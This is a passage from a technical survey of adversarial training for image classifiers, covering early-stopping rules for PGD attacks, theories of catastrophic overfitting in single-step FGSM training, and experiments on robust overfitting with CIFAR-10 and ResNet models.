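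The gap is never negative. It is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every coordinate with a non-zero gradient is already at its limit in the direction that increases the loss. Calculating the gap during PGD takes little extra computation, since the next step needs the same gradient.

On an 8-layer convolutional network trained with 10-step PGD, Wang and colleagues sorted test perturbations into 20 groups by their gap. The groups with smaller gaps had lower accuracy and higher loss, in a roughly linear relation. They also followed 20 individual images through the attack. The gap fell steadily towards zero for all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values. A single threshold on the gap therefore means much the same thing for every image, which a threshold on the loss would not. (*Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2022) nevertheless stops the search at a minimum loss.)

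A small gap does not guarantee a good search. The gap is a local measure, so it is also zero at a poor local maximum. It also shrinks with the gradient. If the gradient in the example were ten times smaller, the gap would be 0.1, although the second coordinate would be just as far from its limit. A network with very small gradients can therefore make an unfinished search look converged.

Wang and colleagues also proved a convergence result for training with approximate perturbations. They assume that the loss is smooth and, within the allowed region, strongly concave in the input with constant $\mu$, so it curves downwards at least that sharply in every direction. A perturbation with gap $c$ then lies within $\sqrt{c/\mu}$ of the true maximiser, which limits the error in the weight update. Their bound on the training gradient contains a term proportional to $c/\mu$ that longer training does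 not remove. The theorem assumes a much simpler loss than these networks have, because a strongly concave loss has only one maximum in the region and Mądry and colleagues found that repeated searches ended far apart.

### Poorly converged attacks early in training

Wang and colleagues found that the gap was much smaller at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. They took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early in training, though it might also reflect smaller gradients at that stage. To test the idea, they used plain FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD for the rest. This improved final robustness. The later PGD searches also improved, with the share of perturbations with a gap below 0.1 rising from under 30% to over 35%.

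They then turned this into a gradual schedule. In epoch $t$, the search for each image stops as soon as its gap falls to

$$c_t=\max\!\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\,0\Big)$$

or when it has taken ten steps of ε/4. On CIFAR-10 they set $c_{\max}=0.5$ and $T'=100$, in a run of 120 epochs. At the start the search may stop with an estimated 0.5 of loss still to gain. By epoch 50 the tolerance is 0.25, and from epoch 100 it is zero, so that nearly every search will run its full length.

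The next table gives their results for the 8-layer network as percentages. C&W is a 30-step attack that replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference between class scores. The curriculum method, by Cai and colleagues, starts without attacks and gradually adds PGD steps during training.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 10-step PGD | 66.3 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
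| Step-count curriculum | 72.4 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Dynamic schedule | 72.2 | 42.4 | 37.3 |

The dynamic schedule raised clean accuracy by 5.9 points without reducing robustness, so in this case a weaker early attack avoided the usual trade-off. However, these are single figures with no spread across seeds, and the baseline's clean accuracy is low. On a much larger WideResNet, the schedule again improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%. None of the networks was tested against AutoAttack, which was released the following year.

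Starting with a smaller perturbation radius, another way to weaken early attacks, had no visible effect. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 while raising the radius from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Clean accuracy was 82.6–82.8%, compared with 82.5% without the ramp, and AutoAttack accuracy was 48.2–48.5%, compared with 48.5%. The two experiments weaken the attack differently, since a smaller radius shortens the perturbation while FGSM keeps it at full length but optimises it poorly. Still, if weak early attacks helped in general, the benefit should probably have appeared here too.

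Pang and colleagues also showed that other settings can easily have larger effects. A slight change in weight decay, which penalises large weights, could change robust accuracy by more than 7 points, which is more than the gain from the dynamic schedule under PGD or C&W.

### Friendly adversarial training

The dynamic schedule stops the attack when further iterations would strengthen it little. A simpler rule is to stop once the network misclassifies the image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested this rule in a side experiment in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), using handwritten characters and synthetic letters in many fonts. Stopping early gave higher accuracy on clean images but lower robustness than running all 40 iterations.

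Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, built a full method on the idea and called it friendly adversarial training. In place of the perturbation with the highest loss, they look for the one with the lowest loss among those that fool the network by a margin $\rho$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\min_{y'}L(\theta,x+\delta,y')\ge\rho$$

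The constraint requires some wrong label $y'$ to have a loss at least $\rho$ below that of the correct label. If no perturbation satisfies the constraint, the attack maximises the loss as usual.

Solving this exactly would be as hard as the original problem, so they approximate it by cutting PGD short:

1. Start at the clean image, with no random noise.
2. Take ordinary PGD steps until the network misclassifies the image.
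3. Take up to $\tau$ further steps, then stop.
4. If the network never misclassifies the image, stop after the usual maximum of $K$ steps.

If the network first misclassifies an image after $t$ steps, the search stops after $\min(t+\tau,K)$ steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) uses this formula with $\tau=2$. Suppose the step size is 2/255 and the network first misclassifies an image after two steps. No coordinate then changes by more than 4/255 with $\tau=0$, or 6/255 with $\tau=1$. An image that the network already gets wrong has $t=0$, so with $\tau=0$ it enters training unperturbed. Setting $\tau=K$ restores ordinary PGD training.

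A reasonable argument for stopping at the first error is that an image already counts against robust accuracy once any allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify it, so raising the loss further doesn't change the score. Zhang and colleagues add that a full attack can move an image far into the region occupied by clean images of another class. They plotted the output of an inner layer of a network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. Full 20-step attacks mixed the two classes, while attacks that stopped at the first error left them mostly separate. Fitting the mixed points might reduce the network's clean accuracy.

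Under this rule, the average search also gets longer over the course of training without anyone setting a threshold, because PGD needs more steps to make the network misclassify an input as the network becomes more robust.

Zhang and colleagues varied $\tau$ on a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, with five runs each. Clean accuracy fell steadily as $\tau$ grew, while robust accuracy rose at first and then levelled off at about $\tau=2$. This suggests that the last few steps of ordinary PGD training reduce clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy.

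Their results for a WideResNet at a test radius of 8/255 look similarly favourable:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Step-count curriculum | 77.4 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| Dynamic schedule | 85.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| Friendly, training radius 8/255 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| Friendly, training radius 16/255 | 87.0 | 49.9 | 48.7 |

Zhang and colleagues copied the first three rows from the paper by Wang and colleagues, and the standard PGD row matches the figures Mądry and colleagues had published for their own network, so the comparison probably spans several training set-ups. The curriculum gained 6 points of clean accuracy on the small network but lost 10 on this one, which suggests that something other than the attack differed.

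The last row shows that the stopping rule also allows training at a larger radius than the test uses. A ResNet-18 trained with ordinary PGD lost most of its robustness at 8/255 when the training radius exceeded about 15/255, while friendly training still worked. The larger radius matters less when the search stops at the first error, because only images that need a larger perturbation to be misclassified receive one.

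Zhang and colleagues also applied the rule to TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed versions of an image. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 86.6%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 56.6% to 56.0%. Increasing the training radius to 16/255 removed the gain in clean accuracy, which fell to 84.4%, but raised PGD accuracy to 57.1%. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested TRADES without the stopping rule at radii 10% and 20% larger, and found that tuning the radius did not always help.

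### The same rule under AutoAttack

Pang and colleagues independently tested the stopping rule, holding everything else fixed. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and raised $\tau$ by one at each of two chosen epochs. They evaluated robustness with 10-step PGD and five restarts.

| Training | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 82.5 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
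| Friendly, $\tau$ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.5 | 52.7 | 46.6 |
| Friendly, $\tau$ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.6 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Friendly, $\tau$ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.7 | 52.9 | 46.0 |

Friendly training raises clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Robust accuracy seems to fall by less than a point under PGD, but it falls by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack, so part of the robustness that appeared to be preserved was resistance to one kind of attack. Friendly training still trades robustness for clean accuracy, though at a fairly good rate.

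The gap between the two tests can be much larger. MMA training, by Ding and colleagues, also uses misclassification to decide when the search stops. Croce and Hein tested one of its CIFAR-10 networks alongside one from Mądry and colleagues. The MMA network had higher accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD (50.1% against 44.8%), but lower accuracy under the full AutoAttack (41.4% against 44.0%) and on clean images. MMA differs from standard training in other ways, so the stopping rule may not be the cause. But a comparison of stopping rules that uses only cross-entropy PGD can rank the networks in the wrong order.

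### Boundary examples alongside the full attack

Friendly training replaces the full attack with a weaker one, while *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) uses both. As 10-step PGD runs, the method saves the first perturbed image that the network misclassifies, which lies close to the decision boundary (the border between regions where the network gives different labels). The network then trains on both this image and the one PGD produces after all 10 steps. The search requires one extra forward pass.

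They added boundary examples to two existing methods for reducing robust overfitting. One uses temporal ensembling (TE), which pulls each prediction towards a running average of the network's earlier predictions on the same image. The other combines TE with small adversarial changes to the weights. These are the results for a ResNet-18 at the end of training, averaged over five runs, with clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second:

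| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TE | 82.7 / 49.0 | 56.9 / 25.1 | 89.8 / 39.7 |
| TE with boundary examples | 84.5 / 48.8 | 58.8 / 25.0 | 90.4 / 39.4 |
| TE and weight perturbation | 80.7 / 50.5 | 57.4 / 26.6 | 91.7 / 49.9 |
| The same with boundary examples | 83.8 / 50.3 | 62.5 / 25.7 | 92.5 / 49.4 |

Clean accuracy rose in every pair, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. AutoAttack accuracy fell in every pair, but by no more than 0.8 points and usually by about 0.2, which is close to the variation between runs. This is a better trade-off than Pang and colleagues found for friendly training, although the networks and the rest of the training differ. Hameed and Buesser also report results for each run's best epoch, but they chose that epoch using the test data.

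The gain in clean accuracy might come from adding an easier example of any kind. When Hameed and Buesser added the loss on the unperturbed image instead of boundary examples, clean accuracy also improved, but robustness fell more. They did not add boundary examples to plain PGD training, so it is unclear how much the result depends on the other two methods.

### Separating length, loss and the start

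Of the three changes that come with fewer steps, dependence on the starting point seems to matter least. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2-step runs, a random start made no clear difference once the steps were long enough to reach the limit from any starting point. Zhang and colleagues' sweep of $\tau$ also suggests this. Their search starts at the clean image, so the perturbation can't depend on a random start, yet stopping the search early still raised clean accuracy and, at the smallest values of $\tau$, lowered robustness.

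Length is harder to separate from loss, because shorter perturbations usually have lower loss too. The corner test described earlier stretched finished 10-step perturbations, changing almost nothing but their length, and robust accuracy hardly moved. The small shortfall in length after ten steps is therefore probably harmless. FGSM perturbations also have full length, but training on them at the same radius ended in collapse, so full length alone isn't enough to make training work. That comparison is weak evidence about milder differences, such as the one between four steps and ten, because catastrophic overfitting dominates the result.

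In one experiment, the effect of perturbation size depended on the image. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the training images on which a perturbation of less than 0.8/255 could already fool the model. Reducing the perturbations on these images to 0.8/255 or to zero left robustness almost unchanged, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. The same reduction on the remaining images badly damaged robustness.

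This may explain why friendly training reduces robustness. It shortens the attack most on the images that are easiest to fool, where full-size perturbations seem to contribute little robustness. But it also stops early on images that take four or five steps to fool, and those probably do need the full attack. We can't tell from the experiment whether robustness falls because the perturbations are smaller or because their loss is lower, since a smaller perturbation limit reduces both.

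The effect of loss could be tested directly by stretching 2-step and 10-step perturbations to the corners of the allowed region and training a network on each. With a clean start, the two attacks would have the same length and no random draw, so they would differ only in how well they chose the signs. The step-size runs of Wang and colleagues come closest to the opposite test, in which loss stays fixed, because their losses were almost the same but robustness differed. This suggests that average loss doesn't capture everything about the search that affects robustness, though the doubt over the number of steps makes it hard to say what is missing.

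### Training recipes in 2026

Multi-step training still supplies the standard baselines. *Robust Alignment* includes ordinary PGD training and TRADES among its main comparisons. The attacks in these two methods traditionally start from different points. Pang and colleagues found that, in the published code, TRADES started from a small Gaussian perturbation, while Rice and colleagues' PGD training drew its starting perturbation uniformly from the whole allowed region. Switching between the two sets of settings could change robust accuracy by about 5 points, but the settings also differed in weight decay and in how the network normalised its activations during the attack, so the starting point may not be the cause.

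Single-step methods have moved towards more randomness. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) begins from a uniform random start, then draws a separate step length for each coordinate, between zero and a maximum that changes during training. The maximum grows when the gradients before and after the step agree, a sign that the loss is close to linear, and shrinks when they don't. The paper's reason for varying the step length is that a fixed one can let the network overfit to perturbations of exactly that size.

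Neither paper establishes which start or how many steps the training attack used for the highest-scoring image classifiers of 2025 and 2026. Benchmarks rank such classifiers mainly by their accuracy under attack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses AutoAttack to measure it. A high rank doesn't show how the training attack was run, because network size, extra data and other training choices also affect the score.

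## What networks learn from single-step perturbations

When catastrophic overfitting sets in, a network becomes more resistant to FGSM just as it loses its resistance to PGD. It must have learned something that works against the perturbations FGSM produces and against few others. Researchers have looked for it in the loss around each image, in individual layers and channels, and in the weights. Most compare a healthy network with a collapsed one, which shows how the two differ but not always what changed first.

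### The collapse, batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked catastrophic overfitting closely by saving a network's weights every 100 batches. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, and its robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three seeds. In the run Pan examined most closely, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so by the end the two attacks were pushing images in unrelated directions.

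Finer measurements showed that the same cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before robustness dropped. Of the validation images that the network initially classified correctly under attack, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image did. These were mostly images on which the correct class scored only slightly higher than the next class, and images became vulnerable in a similar order in a separately trained network (a rank correlation of 0.48). The loss of robustness therefore starts around the harder images, although it looks like a single sudden event when logged once per epoch.

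After the collapse, the network still seemed robust under a 3-step PGD attack, with 86% accuracy, but a 10-step attack defeated it. Pan concludes that the training attack no longer had any effect, so the network was in practice training on clean images. That alone could explain the rise in clean accuracy.

### Abnormal adversarial examples

An attack is supposed to raise the loss. With a random start $\eta$ and a gradient step $\delta$, an abnormal adversarial example is one for which the step lowers it:

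$$L(\theta,x+\eta+\delta,y)<L(\theta,x+\eta,y)$$

This can happen when the loss bends sharply. Suppose that moving an image $a$ units of 1/255 along the FGSM direction changes its loss by $0.1a-0.02a^2$. The loss peaks at 2.5 units and returns to its original value at 5. At 8 units, where FGSM stops, it is 0.48 below that value. PGD takes smaller steps and would stay near the peak. Training on the FGSM point reduces the loss where it is already low and doesn't directly reduce the peak at 2.5 units.

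Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links these abnormal examples to the start of the collapse. In a run with random starts at 16/255, the network collapsed at epoch 9, but Lin maps the loss surface around abnormal examples from epoch 8, so some existed before the collapse. Lin proposes a feedback loop in which a slightly distorted decision boundary produces a few abnormal examples, and training on them distorts the boundary further, which produces more. Suppressing these examples prevented the collapse.

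Abnormal examples may be a symptom of an earlier change. Teymourian and colleagues tracked several warning signs during one FGSM run on CIFAR-10. The most sensitive was the cosine similarity between the loss gradients before and after the attack step, which began to fall at batch 3775. Accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged at around batch 3825. The share of abnormal examples in each batch changed later than the gradients did.

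That order makes sense if the loss surface bends gradually. With 0.01 in place of 0.02 in the example above, the loss peaks at 5 units. The FGSM point at 8 lies beyond the peak, but its loss is still 0.16 above the original value, so the example counts as normal. Abnormal examples appear only once the surface bends sharply enough that the full step lowers the loss. They could then speed up the collapse, as Lin suggests.

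### Pseudo-robust shortcuts

The collapsed network depends on what Lin calls "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which defeat the single-step attack without giving general robustness. To locate them, Lin plotted the loss landscape of individual layers before, during and after the collapse, and compared the singular values of their convolution kernels, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input. Lin's 2024 conference paper, *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, reports that early layers distort sooner and more severely than later ones, and that removing the shortcuts from a collapsed network restores part of its robustness.

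Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, traced the effect to individual channels, the separate feature maps within a layer. They measured how much an attack changed a ResNet-18's activations at five points in the network. The changes were small in a network that had not collapsed. When a network collapsed, they increased sharply, but only in a few channels, which were the same for different images.

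They then set the most affected channels to zero. This raised accuracy on adversarial images and lowered clean accuracy only slightly, until they removed so many channels that clean accuracy fell badly. They infer that the perturbation adds a misleading signal in a few channels and leaves most of the information about the object intact. However, they computed the adversarial images against the complete network. An attack on the reduced network might have exploited other channels, so the test doesn't show that the remaining ones are robust.

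Changing the channels during training links them to the collapse more closely than a before-and-after comparison can. At 12/255, a penalty on the activation differences prevented the collapse, but only at one of the five points. At 8/255, where training had been stable, enlarging the differences in 10% of the channels at that point made the network collapse. Enlarging them in 1% of the channels did not cause a collapse, and with 20% the network failed to train. However, the term that induced the collapse also trained the network to classify adversarial images without the chosen channels, which may have contributed.

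The change in the weights is more diffuse. Pan took a collapsed network and restored the 20% of weight groups that had changed most to their healthy values. Validation accuracy under 10-step PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. Eight large convolutions in the last two of the network's four stages accounted for 58% of the squared change. In a standard ResNet-18, these convolutions hold about 92% of the weights, so the remaining layers, which include the early ones, probably changed more per weight. That would fit the finding about early layers.

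### Overfitting to the size of the perturbation

Teymourian and colleagues argue that the network memorises how far the training attack moves an image. They took a collapsed network that had trained at a radius of 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM at many radii. A smaller radius moves the image less far in the same direction, so the attack should normally be easier to resist. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, and attribute it to perturbations that are large, fixed in size and too similar to one another.

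This is a clear sign that the hump in the worked example exists in real networks. It can't show whether memorising the size caused the collapse, because Teymourian and colleagues tested the network after it had collapsed. Earlier results also suggest that size alone isn't enough to cause collapse. Training stayed stable in the corner test, where every coordinate moved by exactly 8/255, and plain FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 avoided collapse with early stopping. Teymourian and colleagues can partly explain the corner test, since they also blame a lack of variety in direction, and PGD's directions vary more.

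Their training method, SORA, tries to stop at the top of the hump. Let $g$ be the loss gradient at the image, $p$ its sign, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. A step of length $\alpha$ along $p$ changes the loss approximately as follows:

$$L(x+\alpha p)\approx L(x)+\alpha\|g\|_1+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,p^{\top}Hp$$

If the loss bends downwards, it peaks at $\alpha^*=-\|g\|_1/(p^{\top}Hp)$. Computing $H$ would be far too expensive, but the gradient after the step, $g'$, is roughly $g+\alpha Hp$, and ordinary training can supply it at almost no extra cost. Substituting it gives

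$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1}$$

In the example with the peak at 2.5, the slope along the attack direction is 0.1 at the image and −0.22 at the FGSM point. The ratio is therefore −2.2, and $8/(1+2.2)$ gives 2.5, which matches the peak. The working version replaces the $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant of about 5/255, caps the result at twice the perturbation radius, and uses a running average of the ratio from earlier batches.

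On CIFAR-10 the cap applied almost throughout, so the curvature estimate had very little effect. When the cap applies, SORA gives each coordinate a random step between 0 and 16, which amounts to a fixed step of 8 plus uniform noise of ±8. It also uses a random start of ±8 and doesn't clip to the perturbation radius. This makes it close to N-FGSM, except that the combined noise is more often small and half of it is added after the gradient is calculated. Their scores are also close, with SORA reaching 79.90% clean accuracy and 48.64% under 10-step PGD, and N-FGSM reaching 79.05% and 48.73%.

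The curvature estimate mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images on which single-step training collapses more easily. The full method reached 45.6% accuracy under 10-step PGD. Accuracy fell to 17.2% without the adaptive step length, but only to 45.4% without the random sampling of lengths. Teymourian and colleagues stress both components, but on this data adjusting the step to the loss surface mattered far more than varying it randomly.

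### Backdoor triggers and planted features

A backdoor attack adds a trigger pattern to some of the training images, so that the trained network gives the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger appears. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by adding patterns to all the images without changing their labels. A network trained on such data learns the patterns and does badly on clean images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, regard the collapse as a weaker version of this. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. They argue that the perturbation contains a faint pattern common to all images of a class, which the network learns to recognise.

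To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a training term that rewards differences between each perturbation and its class average. In a ResNet-18 trained with random starts at 16/255, the term raised final accuracy from 0.00% to 21.00% under 50-step PGD and from 0.00% to 14.76% under AutoAttack, but lowered clean accuracy from 80.80% to 73.34%. It also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100 and with a second training method.

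Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the class patterns exist. But the training term could prevent the collapse for other reasons, for example by making the perturbations more varied. The term's formula also depends on the sign of the gradient. Because the sign function is flat almost everywhere, the term as written would pass no gradient to the weights, so its effect must come from some detail of the implementation.

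Two of their other measurements fit the account less well. Perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct at epoch 5, when training was stable, but overlapped completely at epoch 20, after the collapse. FGSM perturbations within a class were also less alike than PGD perturbations, whereas a common trigger should make them more alike. They respond that the class pattern is only a small part of each perturbation, which is why they call the trigger weak.

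They also fine-tuned the collapsed network on clean images for one epoch, which is a remedy for backdoors. When they fine-tuned all the weights, adversarial training then stayed stable in all three random-start runs, though they warn that the collapse tends to return. Fine-tuning on clean images would probably disrupt other kinds of shortcut too, so this result doesn't show that the network had learned a trigger in particular.

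Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested more directly whether a pattern that reveals the label can start a collapse. In their 2022 paper *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, they planted such a pattern in the data before training:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y)$$

Here $v(y)$ is a fixed pattern for class $y$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The pattern makes images easier to classify but can't provide robustness by itself. Single-step training on the altered images collapsed at much smaller radii than training on the originals. Because the experimenters controlled the pattern, this is good evidence that an easy, fragile feature can trigger the collapse. It doesn't establish that ordinary photographs contain features that do the same, or that FGSM's perturbations add them.

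### Drift in the weights

Pan argues that the network gains almost nothing by collapsing, whereas the shortcut and trigger accounts assume that it gains something. In Pan's account, the weights drift out of the robust region because the training loss doesn't keep them there.

The evidence comes from comparing the current weights with their moving average over recent updates. The averaged network kept 44–46% accuracy under 10-step PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then evaluated the network along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack along the way. On paths from after the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its PGD accuracy, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level and was no lower at the collapsed end. If the loss is that flat, its gradient does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust ones.

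The loss may be less flat than a 7.5% change suggests. Pan used label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the network to keep some of its confidence on wrong classes. With that target, the loss is about 1.5 for perfect predictions and 2.3 for uniform guessing. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change is 0.11 to 0.17, or roughly a seventh to a fifth of that range. The choice of endpoints may also hide an improvement, because averaging weights often lowers a network's loss, which makes the averaged network a demanding baseline. Comparing the current weights before and after the collapse would show more directly whether training had improved the network.

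A more serious difficulty with the idea of aimless wandering is that Pan's theory assumes the drift has no persistent direction, which Pan acknowledges is not true of plain FGSM, the method used in these measurements. With plain FGSM, the average eventually drifts too, and resetting the weights to it doesn't rescue training. A persistent direction suggests that something pushes the weights towards collapse, possibly a shortcut that slightly lowers the FGSM loss.

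### What the accounts predict about noise

Teymourian and colleagues make the most explicit prediction: noise should prevent the collapse by making the size of the perturbation vary. They add that doubling the noise range on CIFAR-10 makes the space of possible starts $2^{3072}$ times larger. That number says little about how far an image moves along the attack direction, however. N-FGSM adds noise of up to ±16 to each coordinate at a radius of 8, but averaged over 3,072 coordinates, the contribution along the FGSM direction has a standard deviation of only

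$$\frac{16/\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx 0.17$$

If the noise hardly affects the gradient signs, every image moves almost exactly 8 units in the FGSM direction, as it would without noise. The movement varies widely between coordinates, but the network almost never trains on a uniformly shorter step like the 2/255 one that exposed the collapsed network. The noise mostly moves images at right angles to the FGSM direction. If overfitting to step size is the problem, noise must help indirectly, perhaps by making it harder for the network to maintain a narrow hump around every image.

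The backdoor account makes a less definite prediction, because noise affects some patterns more than others. Zhao and colleagues found that adding random noise when training on unlearnable data raised clean accuracy from 13.58% to 94.22% if each image had a separate pattern. For patterns shared by a class, they instead tested a penalty on outlying weights and compared it with adversarial training. They describe the FGSM trigger as shared by a class, so the noise result doesn't directly apply to it, though noise might still mask a weak enough trigger.

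Pan offers no specific prediction and notes that random starts change the attack rather than the weights. In the drift account, noise could help by making the training loss more sensitive to the drift, but it might also do harm, since random fluctuations in the updates move the weights along the flat direction. Neither possibility readily explains why de Jorge and colleagues found that, with an unclipped step of 10/255, noise of ±4/255 failed to prevent the collapse and ±8/255 succeeded. That result fits more naturally with the idea that noise has to drown out a pattern, though none of these accounts predicted where the threshold would lie.

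### Adding noise after the collapse

Noise can also help a network that has already collapsed. Zhao and colleagues (2024) added uniform noise to test images without changing the network's weights. The next table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as percentages. The attack radius was 16/255, twice the usual value, and the adversarially trained networks had been trained at the same radius.

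| Network | Noise on test inputs | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary training | ±16/255 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random start, collapsed | none | 71.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Random start, collapsed | ±16/255 | 85.8 | 46.6 | 26.9 |
| Start from past perturbations, collapsed | ±16/255 | 88.5 | 58.5 | 43.5 |
| Start from past perturbations, penalty prevents collapse | ±16/255 | 64.1 | 36.8 | 27.4 |

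With noise, the best collapsed network beat the stable one on every measure. The amount of noise mattered. With ±10/255 instead of ±16/255, that network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.3%. Noise even improved the clean accuracy of the collapsed random-start network, possibly because it had trained only on perturbed images, which resemble noisy inputs more than clean ones.

Zhao and colleagues use the channels described earlier to explain the recovery. The attack on a collapsed network works mainly through a few sensitive channels, and its perturbation is fragile enough for random noise to disrupt. The network can then still recognise the object using the remaining channels. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that the collapse may not need fixing.

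The evaluation behind these scores appears to compute each perturbation against the network without noise and add the noise afterwards, so the attack targets a different system from the one that classifies the image. The scores therefore may not measure robustness in the usual sense. They would be extraordinarily high if they did, since N-FGSM reached 19.0% under AutoAttack at the same radius with a similar network. A
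 targeted version of AutoAttack's PGD also suggests a problem with the evaluation. It is normally a strong attack, but it left 62.0% accuracy, more than the 58.5% under ordinary PGD.

An attacker who knows about the noise can allow for it by drawing several noise samples at each step, computing the loss gradient for each noisy copy of the image, and moving along the average gradient. This favours perturbations that work across different noise samples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this approach in 2018 to defeat several defences that relied on randomness.

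It would probably work here too. The ordinary network in the table gained nothing from noise, so noise alone provides no protection. And if Pan is right that a collapsed network effectively trains on clean images, training does nothing to keep the channels that recognise the object robust. An informed attacker could target those channels instead of the fragile ones.

Zhao and colleagues report a piece of evidence on the other side, which is that adversarial images they computed against stable networks had little effect on a collapsed one. But an attack designed for another network is usually weaker than one designed for the target, so this test is a poor substitute for an informed attack. Their main results include no attack that averages over the noise, so they establish the recovered accuracy only against an attacker who doesn't know about the noise.

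## What networks fit late in multi-step training

Multi-step training usually avoids the sudden collapse, but robust overfitting still occurs. By the end of training, the network resists nearly every attack on its training images, but something it learned late works only on those images. It could have fit a detail of the images, their labels or the perturbations.

A network can't easily memorise particular perturbations, because PGD computes a new one for each image in every epoch, using the updated weights. A network that resists nearly all of them has probably learned to give the right label throughout the region around each training image, at least at the points PGD reaches. But the perturbations might become harder to learn from as training goes on.

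### Training a new network on saved perturbations

Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, tested that possibility with what they call induced distribution experiments. The name comes from the idea that the attack on each version of the network turns the original images into a new data distribution. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network with PGD and save its weights at intervals (the checkpoints).
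2. Run PGD against one checkpoint on every training and test image, and keep the results as a fixed perturbed training set and a fixed perturbed test set.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the perturbed training set, in the ordinary way, with no further attack.
4. Measure the new network's error on the perturbed test set, then repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other checkpoints.

Between checkpoints 80 and 120, the new network's average test error rose from 3.6% to 23.89% on CIFAR-10 and from 19% to 48.99% on CIFAR-100. Robust overfitting set in over the same period. On ten ImageNet classes, overfitting and the rise in error both began earlier, and the error went from 21.65% at checkpoint 20 to 38.52% at checkpoint 60. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the error stayed low throughout. Tian and Mao ran each experiment with five seeds.

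On CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay reduced both the robust generalisation gap (the difference between robust error on test and training images) and the new network's error, and weaker weight decay increased both.

Tian later repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a PreAct ResNet-18. In every row of this table, the new network reached zero training error:

| Images used to train and test the new network | Test error |
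|---|---|
| Clean | 4.13% |
| Perturbed against an untrained network | 6.06% |
| Perturbed against the network at epoch 80 | 11.38% |
| Perturbed against the network at epoch 200 | 24.89% |

The late figure is close to the earlier paper's, but the figure at epoch 80 is three times as high. The difference may be due to the network, since the earlier paper's main CIFAR-10 plot used a much larger Wide ResNet.

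The earlier paper's 3.6% error is close to what one would expect on clean images, which is surprising for images altered to hide their class. One possible reason is that PGD uses the correct label, so its perturbations against a fixed network may contain information about that label, as in the backdoor account of FGSM. Tian cites a finding that perturbations against random two-layer networks are linearly separable, which is consistent with this explanation. If so, part of the later rise might come from the perturbations containing less information about the label.

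### Why the result is a correlation

Both quantities rise during training, and weight decay affects both. Neither fact shows that harder perturbations cause robust overfitting, because weight decay also changes the network in many other ways.

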